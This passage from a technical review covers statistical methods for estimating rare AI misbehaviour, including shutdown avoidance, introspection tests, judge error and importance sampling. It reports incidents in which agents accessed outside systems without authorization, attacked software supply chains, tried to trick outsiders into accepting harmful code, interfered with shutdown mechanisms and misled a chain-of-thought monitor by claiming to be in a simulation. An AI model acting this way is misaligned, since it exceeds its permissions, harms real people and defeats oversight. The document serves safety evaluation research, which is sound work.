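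Users see only the last layer's output, so a probability read at layer 60 is not an elicitation probability. It shows that the model contains information that would almost never appear in its answers under the present prompt. A different prompt or more training might bring it out. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a result that suggests how. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, disabling the internal patterns behind refusals in another model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

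### When "yes" means something else

Injecting a change into a model's internal activity can also make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, the model's log-odds of "yes" were about −4 when it was asked whether it detected one. The strongest injection at the first layer raised them by 3.19. After adjusting for the model's preference for "no", this looked like 97% accuracy. But the same injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer was "no". Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift toward "yes".

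Control questions also need to be measured in log-odds. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online study of 14 open models, explains why controls based on probabilities or counts of "yes" answers can miss a general shift toward "yes". Suppose an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the log-odds start at −1, the probability rises from 27% to 88%. If they start at −12, as they might for a question about whether the Earth is flat, it rises only from 0.0006% to 0.012%, which looks like no change. This objection applies to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' obvious questions, because they report those results as changes in probability.

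In log-odds, the detection question's average advantage over factual questions in the online study was close to zero, though individual models ranged from +4.1 to −2.8. Injection mostly pulled strong answers toward uncertainty, so a firm "no" became weaker and, in several models, so did a firm "yes". The same effect could distort a comparison between models. If the third model in the example above were less certain about everything than the first, its log-odds for avoiding shutdown could rise from −6 to −2 without any change specific to shutdown. A tester can check for this by asking the third model unrelated questions that had log-odds near −6 in the first. Greater uncertainty alone could not raise the log-odds above zero, so it wouldn't explain the fourth model's 0.5.

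Lederman and Mahowald used closer controls and got mixed results. At one setting where Qwen3-235B appeared to detect injections well, it also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16% of coherent trials. Claims of detection were still more common than either, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains at such settings. They report no false positives without injection, but they ran only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so by the rule of three the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

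Even when a model does detect an injected thought, it may be detecting only a general anomaly and not the specific concept. When Qwen3-235B reported detecting a thought but named the wrong one, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, which suggests that it detected something unusual without identifying it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, with no direct change to its internal activity. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are detecting anomalies in general. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could partly recover from the model's inner layers which of nine concepts they had injected, which would not be possible if the model registered only a general anomaly. They accept that the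 injected pattern may simply have persisted in those layers.

### Option order and wording

In a forced-choice test, a preference for the letter A or for the first option can look like a preference for what it says. If s is the log-odds of avoiding shutdown and b is the model's bias toward A, the two possible orders give:

"avoid" as option A: s + b

"avoid" as option B: s − b

The average of the two scores is s, and half their difference is b. For example, if the scores are −1 and −5, s is −3 and b is 2. The estimated probability of avoiding shutdown is then about 5%, whereas using only one order would have given either 27% or 0.7%. This correction assumes that the bias is the same size in both orders. Hahami and colleagues used a similar swap in a second experiment, in which Llama had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its accuracy reached 83% when the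 injection came in an early layer, which a bias toward "yes" or toward one position can't explain.

Wording is harder to correct for because a question can be worded in far more than two ways. With nothing injected, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% when the question followed only a description of the experiment, and 47% when a poetic text came between the description and the question. In log-odds, the answer moved from about −6.2 to −0.1, nearly the whole gap between the first and last models in the example. Such effects also don't carry over between models. The document in favor of AI introspection raised detection accuracy in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but cut it from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B.

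Reading log-probabilities removes the random error from sampling an answer, but not the error from using only one wording of a question. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which asks models whether someone has altered them, uses 240 versions of each question, combining ten framings, four instructions and six answer formats, some with the labels in a different order. A test of shutdown avoidance needs similar variety, and its results should include both the average and the spread across versions.

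### What a model's answer about itself measures

Models can also answer fluently about themselves without drawing on their internal state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) examined whether models can report their own temperature setting. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), whatever the actual setting, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, the same guesses anyone could have made from reading the sentences.

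In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the log-probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Likewise, the probability that a model answers "I would resist shutdown" may reveal little about the probability it assigns to an actual act of resistance.

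Martorell and Bianchi checked self-ratings against internal activity in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they trained detectors for four states, including happiness and interest, and asked for a rating after every turn of 100 conversations. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by probability. For happiness, this average correlated more strongly with the detector (0.44) than the most likely digit (0.35) or a sampled digit (0.31) did, so the probabilities contained information that was lost in the written number.

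That correlation, however, is with the model's state after the question. Where ratings tracked the detectors at all, the state before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, while the state after it explained 13.6%. The question itself shifted the detector readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. A precise score can therefore describe a state that the question created. Larger models did no better at reporting the earlier state. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their detectors may be picking up the emotion in the text rather than a state of the model.

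### One string among many wordings

In free text, the log-probability of a single string is only a lower bound on that of the behavior, because many different replies can show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a judge to look for shutdown avoidance when a user is thinking of replacing an AI system. Objections about transition risks, money already spent or the loss of institutional memory count if they serve to keep the system running, even if they don't mention shutdown or the model's own wishes. If a model had a thousand such replies, each with a probability of one in a million, the behavior would occur about once in a thousand responses, and a tester who scored only one reply would underestimate its probability by a factor of a thousand.

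Jones and colleagues describe the trade-off between three ways of testing for dangerous chemical instructions: scoring one complete harmful sentence, scoring only its most informative keyword after supplying the words before it, and sampling many replies to count those containing the keyword. The first two each need a single pass through the model. Scoring the keyword gives higher probabilities, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring the quantity of interest but takes the most compute.

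A forced choice avoids the problem of many wordings by allowing only one wording per option. However, it can overestimate a behavior, because the options may include one that the model might never have brought up in its own words. A model that scores 12% on a shutdown question may therefore resist shutdown in fewer than 12% of its free responses.

Reasoning models complicate matters further. The probability of an answer depends on the chain of thought before it, and a tester needs the average over all the chains the model might write:

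P(A) = average of P(A | chain)

Suppose 98% of chains lead to a probability of 0.01% for avoiding shutdown, and 2% lead to 95%. The true probability is about 1.9%, but a tester who reads it after one chain will get either 0.01% or 95%. The tester should average the probabilities over many chains, not the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds here would give about 0.013%, roughly 150 times too low. The tester must sample about 150 chains to have a 95% chance of including even one dangerous chain. The log-probability still makes each chain more informative, but rare chains are as hard to find as any other rare response. The studies above mostly avoid this difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and Martorell and Bianchi told their models to output only a number.

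This method is also limited because companies often withhold the log-probabilities of closed models. Lindsey's published detection rates for Claude come from sampled answers, and Singh and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on the same model because it isn't accessible outside Anthropic. Testers without log-probabilities have to estimate them from repeated samples or use open models, which may behave differently.

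### From answers to actions

For safety, the main question is whether these scores predict what a model does when it can act. Most direct comparisons are discouraging. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about their preferences, then tested them in scenarios built from the same statements. Models that scored higher on a trait often did not rank higher on it in the scenarios. The mismatch might arise because personality questionnaires for humans ask about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested that explanation with 300 new items on habits such as excessive refusal and flattering agreement. Each model answered every item 30 times. The self-reports again failed to match behavior, except on how wordy the models were.

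Other results are more favorable. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which covers 11 models and four behavioral tasks, describes the agreement between self-reports and behavior as selective. It notes that earlier studies asked the questions and set the tasks in separate sessions, which may have hidden some of the agreement. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have access to their own tendencies that outsiders lack. Lederman and Mahowald also cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. The main weakness of this evidence for predicting agents' behavior is that it may not extend to long tasks. The models in *Looking Inward* struggled to predict their behavior in tasks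 with long outputs, such as writing a story, and an agent's run can be much longer.

Forced choices come closer to measuring action when the model has to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models showed stable preferences, such as for less tedious work, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. This is good evidence that forced choices can measure something lasting. But the experimenters still supplied the options, and preferring less tedious work is very different from resisting shutdown.

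An agent's situation can also give it a reason to act that a questionnaire leaves out. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave leading models tools and an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism, and some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to complete a task. A model could do that and still give "avoid shutdown" very low log-odds on a question that mentions no task.

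None of these studies compares the log-odds on a shutdown question with how often the same models resist shutdown in agent runs. Until someone makes that comparison across many models, a rise in log-odds from −6 to −2 is a reason to run the more expensive agent tests, but not a substitute for them.

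## Counting rare behaviors by repeated sampling

The most direct way to learn how often a model misbehaves is to run it many times and count the cases. Counting works on closed models, includes the chain of thought, and covers every wording the judge recognizes. Besides the cost, it has two main problems. Repeated runs of one scenario reveal little about other scenarios, and when a behavior is rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

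### What stays fixed and what varies

To estimate an elicitation probability, a tester fixes the model, the query, the temperature and any safeguards, then samples many complete responses. With an agent, the tester must also fix the tools, the files, the starting state of the computer and the limit on steps. Only the model's random token choices and their consequences should vary. The tester must reset the environment after every run, because anything one run leaves behind can influence the next.

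A tester can also fix the first part of a run and resample the rest. Anthropic (2026) did this when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original run had ended unusually well.

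That figure depends on everything the model had already done in the transcript, so it isn't the rate at which fresh runs would end well. It is also hard to extrapolate to longer runs. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

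### Many runs of a few scenarios

Anthropic also restarted nine models just before a harmful step in three of the transcripts and measured how often each model declined to take it. Claude Opus 5 declined every time in one transcript, about half the time in another and almost never in the third. Taking more samples from the first transcript would not have revealed how rarely the model declined in the third.

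Suppose a tester writes 20 shutdown scenarios, runs each 100 times and finds 40 cases of resistance, a behavior rate of 2%. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.6%. But if all 40 cases came from one scenario, another set of 20 might contain no such scenario, or three. To allow for this, the tester should calculate the share of cases in each scenario, average the shares, and base the standard error on how much they differ:

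standard error = √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (J(J − 1)) )

Here pᵢ is the share in scenario i, p̄ is the average share and J is the number of scenarios. If the share is 40% in one scenario and zero in the other 19, the standard error is 2 percentage points, more than six times the first figure.

The usual interval, about two standard errors either side of the average, would run from −2% to 6%, but a rate can't be negative. A bootstrap avoids this problem. The tester draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates their average rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0% to 6%.

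Even this interval is too narrow, because a bootstrap can only reuse the scenarios that the tester wrote. Finding one bad scenario in 20 is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 25% of all such scenarios being bad. If 25% were bad, and the model resisted in 40% of runs of each bad scenario, the behavior rate would be 10%. These calculations also treat the scenarios as a random sample from some larger set, which hand-written tests rarely are.

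The interval of 1.4% to 2.6% is still roughly right for how often the model would resist in these same 20 scenarios. A tester should report both intervals, explain what each one estimates, and publish the number of runs and cases for every scenario so that others can check the intervals.

More runs per scenario would hardly help answer the wider question. Ten times as many runs would leave the standard error at about 2 points, while ten times as many scenarios with a similar mix would cut it to about 0.6. Anthropic makes the same point about one of its charts, where more samples from the same actions would have added very little precision because such samples are highly correlated. For larger tests with several levels of grouping, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published HiBayES, a framework for fitting statistical models that include those levels.

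### A distribution of probabilities

Differences between queries also affect what happens when users try repeatedly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) predicts the share of test items that will produce at least one success within k attempts. An item might be a math problem or a harmful request, and a success is whatever outcome the tester is counting. For an item with success probability p, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − p)^k, but p differs between items and the tester doesn't know it.

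Kazdan and colleagues assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many items close to zero. The number of successes s in b samples of one item then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

P(s successes in b samples) = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

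C(b, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the b samples succeed, and B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The method finds the α and β that make the observed counts for all items most probable. The predicted share of items with a success within k attempts is then

1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The shape matters a great deal. In all three rows below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average:

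| Success probabilities of the items | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every item | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 99 | 50% | 91% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 22% | 37% |

In the last row, a few items account for most of the successes, and most items would produce none even after 1,000 attempts.

The most common earlier method calculated the success rate for each small k, fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, and extended it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that a power law may hold only for large k, if at all. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%. Another method sorted the estimated probabilities into bins before fitting a beta distribution, and consistently predicted too few successes at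 large k.

### Spending samples on the hard items

Kazdan and colleagues also change how the tester spends the samples. Each new sample goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. Items that succeed easily soon stop receiving samples. Whether an item succeeds 25% or 75% of the time hardly matters for 1,000 attempts, since either will almost certainly succeed at least once. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of samples for an item is proportional to

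√( p(1 − p)^(2k − 1) )

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, that means items that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so the rule only approximates this. The beta-binomial fit remains valid because the formula allows a different number of samples for each item, and the choice of item depends only on earlier results. AISI's open-source tool optstop applies a related idea to evaluations in general and keeps sampling where uncertainty is high.

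Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per item on programming problems, math problems and the harmful requests in AdvBench. They gave their method and the alternatives a small part of the data, then compared each method's predictions for 10 to 1,000 attempts with the full records. Their method's predictions were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth that of the alternatives.

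On this data, they found it hard to separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit. Simulations give a rough idea of each effect. In one, with 64 items, 256 samples in total and k = 1,000, the typical error was about 17 percentage points for the method with bins, 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit with equal sampling and 0.2 for the same fit with the new rule. But the simulated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the model's main assumption was exactly true.

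The sampling rule will often make little difference for rare misbehavior. Until a query produces a case, all queries are tied and the rule spreads samples evenly. Kazdan and colleagues also report little or no advantage when most items are hard. The fit can't help if there are no cases, because the likelihood is then highest for a rate of zero. They could not test the method on probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, because their records contain only 10,000 attempts per item.

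The model also assumes that every attempt is an independent draw with the same probability, which excludes users who learn from each refusal and change their approach. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to repeated adversarial attempts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let s now be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and f its false-flag rate, the share of harmless responses it flags. If the true behavior rate is p, the judge flags a share q of all responses:

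q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The correction formula works well for common behaviors. Suppose the true rate is 20%, and the judge catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other responses. The judge then flags 19.08% of all responses, and the formula recovers the true rate of 20%. If the false-flag rate were twice what the tester believed, the corrected estimate would be off by only about 0.1 percentage points.

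Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. In a million responses, the same judge will flag 9.5 of the 10 real cases on average, along with about 1,000 harmless responses. An uncorrected count would overstate the rate a hundredfold. The correction gives the right answer only if the tester knows the false-flag rate almost exactly:

| False-flag rate the tester assumes | Estimated cases per million |
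|---|---|
| 0.09% | 115 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 10 |
| 0.11% | −95 |

An error of even 0.01 percentage points in the judge's false-flag rate makes the estimate useless. To measure the rate that precisely, someone must label about 100,000 harmless responses by hand, of which the judge would flag about 100, give or take 10. Reducing the uncertainty to half the true rate of the behavior would take about 40 million labeled responses. Sampling more responses from the model doesn't help, because an error in the false-flag rate distorts the estimate by the same amount regardless of sample size. Even if a tester knew the false-flag rate exactly, the number of false flags in a sample of one million responses would vary randomly by about 32, more than three times the 9.5 real cases.

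Checking the flagged responses takes much less work. A person can read 1,000 of them and find the nine or ten real cases. A second judge with the same error rates would leave about nine real cases and one false one, if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Two similar models may well make the same mistakes, so a person should still read the responses that remain. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of automated judges.

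Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in several stages for more incidents like the four it had already found. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Checking the cases a judge flags does not recover the ones it misses, and a judge may be worst at spotting the most serious cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' chains of thought for sabotage and recklessness, and they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which misled the monitor. A judge that catches 95% of obvious examples may therefore catch far fewer of the cases in which the model explains its actions away.

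Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single judge. Subtracting one model's flag rate from another's cancels the judge's false flags when they occur at the same rate for both models, but not when one model's harmless responses look more suspicious than the other's.

### Out-of-scope actions in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous use. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive outsiders into accepting harmful code. A person stopped it, and AISI found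 no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. That gives these counts per run:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Share | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

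The runs were not independent, so they don't meet the assumption behind the calculation that a difference this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about one time in 50. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one. The test shows that Mythos 5 can do this without being told to, but 21% is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a properly reset environment.

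The rate also applies to particular conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made going beyond the intended task look like the only way to solve the challenge. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make such behavior more likely, although agents sometimes acted this way even with the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It says it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior is in other settings.

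For the models with few or no cases, the test was too small to be reassuring. The detection floor was about 7% for 43 runs and 9% for 35. A model that did this in 1% of runs would have had a 65% chance of showing no cases in 43 independent runs. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, so one that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have had about an 8% chance of showing no cases.

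### Rates that depend on the test

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in simulations and reported that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI says its own alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true because the two organizations used different sets of queries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

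A very large simulation shows a similar mix. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, reports 34 flags at the third severity level or higher for Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 1,100 if the flags were independent. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

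If this simulation had produced no flags, it could have ruled out flag rates above about 1 in 18,000, more than 1,000 times lower than the detection floors for Mythos 5 and Sol in AISI's test. However, measuring such low rates requires a very accurate judge, because a false-flag rate of only 0.06% would be enough to produce all of Astra's flags. The finding that Astra had fewer flags than Sol is more reliable, provided the judge was equally accurate for both models and Sol performed a similar number of tasks.

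One model's measured rate can vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's simulated security challenge, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with the 21% of runs in AISI's test. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time in Anthropic's challenge. They acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

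The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs across three incidents, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. The wider search of 481 million transcripts covered seven runs across four incidents, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where a model may have had no reason or opportunity to attack anything.

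## Estimating rare responses to a fixed query

Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% by counting cases takes about a million responses. Physicists and engineers have two ways to reduce that number. Importance sampling, which here means sampling from an altered model, is one. The other is splitting, which keeps the original model but draws more samples from partial responses that seem to be heading toward the behavior. Four studies from 2026 apply these or closely related methods to language models. All four estimate elicitation probabilities for fixed queries, which is a separate problem from rare inputs.

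### Correcting for an altered model

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge finds the behavior in x and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability P is a sum over all possible responses:

P = Σ p(x) h(x)

Now take a second model, the proposal model, which gives response x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

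P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The tester samples n responses from the proposal model, gives each one that shows the behavior a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, adds up these weights, and divides by n.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled responses show the behavior, and their average weight is 0.0005. The estimated probability of the behavior is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The tester calculates each response's weight from its log-probabilities under the two models. The method works for behaviors that can be worded in many ways, because the samples supply the wordings.

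The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. The only condition is that the proposal model can produce every harmful response that the original model can. How far a single estimate will be from the truth depends on two quantities. One is r, the share of the proposal model's responses that show the behavior. The other is v, the standard deviation of the weights among those responses, divided by their mean. A formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, amounts to

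(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + v²/r]

With r = 0.2 and equal weights, reaching a 10% error takes 400 samples instead of a million. With v = 1 it takes 900, and with v = 10 about 50,000. A good proposal model therefore makes harmful responses common while raising the probability of each by about the same factor. A perfect one would produce a harmful response every time, and every weight would equal P, but building it would require already knowing P.

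### Why the weights become unstable

Equal weights are hard to achieve because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each token in a response 1.05 times the probability that the proposal model gives it, the weight is about 17,000 after 200 tokens. If the ratio is instead equally likely to be 1.05 or 1/1.05 at each token, the ratios mostly cancel, and the weight after 200 tokens is typically within a factor of two of 1.

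The worst errors come from harmful responses that the proposal model hardly ever gives. Suppose a model can resist shutdown in two ways, by arguing or by quietly editing a file, and each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the true total is 1 in 10,000. The proposal model argues in 20% of its responses but edits the file in only 1 in 100,000. In a test of 500 responses, the harmful ones will almost always all be arguments with the same small weight, and the tester will estimate about 1 in 20,000, half the true value. About once in 200 tests, a file edit will appear with a weight of 5. That one response adds 0.01 to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high.

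The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the correct value over all such tests, but nearly every individual test gives an estimate that is too low. The usual check doesn't reveal this, because the weights the tester sees are perfectly even. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own stability check, which can't detect harmful responses that never appear in the sample.

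### Steering a model toward the behavior

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five safety-trained open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any tricks to get around refusals. They compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1:

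| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

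The judge, a small model trained for this test set, could have inflated the last column. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged response in 10,000 samples even if the model never misbehaved. The judge seems to have been more accurate than this on Olmo's responses, because even if all of Olmo's flags were false and spread evenly over the requests, the false-flag rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. It may have made more mistakes on the other models' responses.

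Angell and colleagues then built proposal models by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction found by comparing two contrasting sets of examples. Stronger steering makes the behavior more common but the weights less even. Two adjustments limit the damage:

- The proposal model can mix in a share α of the original model's probabilities at every token. No token's ratio can then exceed 1/α.
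- It can switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every later ratio is exactly 1, so the weight stops changing. With a switch after 20 tokens, a ratio of 1.05 compounds to only 2.7.

To choose the steering strength, the share and the switching point, they sampled responses under random settings and picked the setting that made the harmful responses most probable, weighting each response by its probability under the original model. They did this on a tenth of the requests and used the resulting proposal model for all of them.

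With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. This comparison doesn't include the work of building the proposal model.

The direct counts can't fully support the claim about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 10,000 responses contain one case on average, and a single observed case is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with no cases in the direct count, so a request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 could be included only if a case appeared by chance, which would make its reference value at least ten times too high. The evidence is much better for probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and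 above, where the direct count contains ten or more cases on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values are less reliable for the rarest behaviors.

Two further tests measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts). These come closer to propensities such as power-seeking, because the queries don't ask for anything harmful. For each behavior, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. A larger model judged whether each answer was coherent and showed the behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

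### From one query to many

A precise estimate for one query may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful responses. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst version. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so they checked 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 responses each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst versions. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

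Some of the estimates are far too small to check. For another request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response is 5 in a trillion. This could be right, or it could be too low because the proposal model missed the most likely harmful responses, as in the file-editing example.

They also used the estimates to predict worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among n new queries. If F(t) is the share of test queries with a probability of at most t, and the new queries come independently from the same source, then

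P(worst-query risk is above t) = 1 − F(t)^n

For example, if 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests, and the predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The formula also can't predict probabilities higher than any in the test set. Predicting those requires extreme-value theory.

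### Training the proposal model

Steering requires examples of the behavior, and Yang and colleagues point out that for a very rare behavior, finding them is itself a rare-event problem. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, instead changes the weights of a copy of the model by training. They tested it only on harmless words and mild profanity. It works as follows:

1. Sample 128 responses from the copy.
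2. Score them with a search signal, a quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, such as the average log-probability of a target word.
3. Subtract a penalty for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. Adjust the copy to increase the result. If the weights are becoming too uneven, make the penalty larger for the next round, and otherwise make it smaller.
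5. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw new responses and calculate the importance-sampling estimate from them.

The search signal can differ from the definition of the event. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. The signal could be the probability of the delete command, even though the command often fails without the permissions. An overly broad signal only wastes samples, but one that misses some harmful responses can cause the two-way error described above.

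The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most events required a particular word or word fragment to appear in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens after a prompt such as "Once upon a time". Others required three words, in a fixed order or any order, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

They chose these events because they could find the true probabilities by another method. As the model writes an ordinary response, they add up the probabilities it gives the target token at each position, stopping once the token appears. The average of these sums over many responses equals the probability that the token appears, even if it never appears in the sample. With about a million responses, the standard error was 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 in a billion and 1.3% for one at 1.1 in a billion.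 A direct count would need about 100 billion responses to get the error down to 10% for the rarer event.

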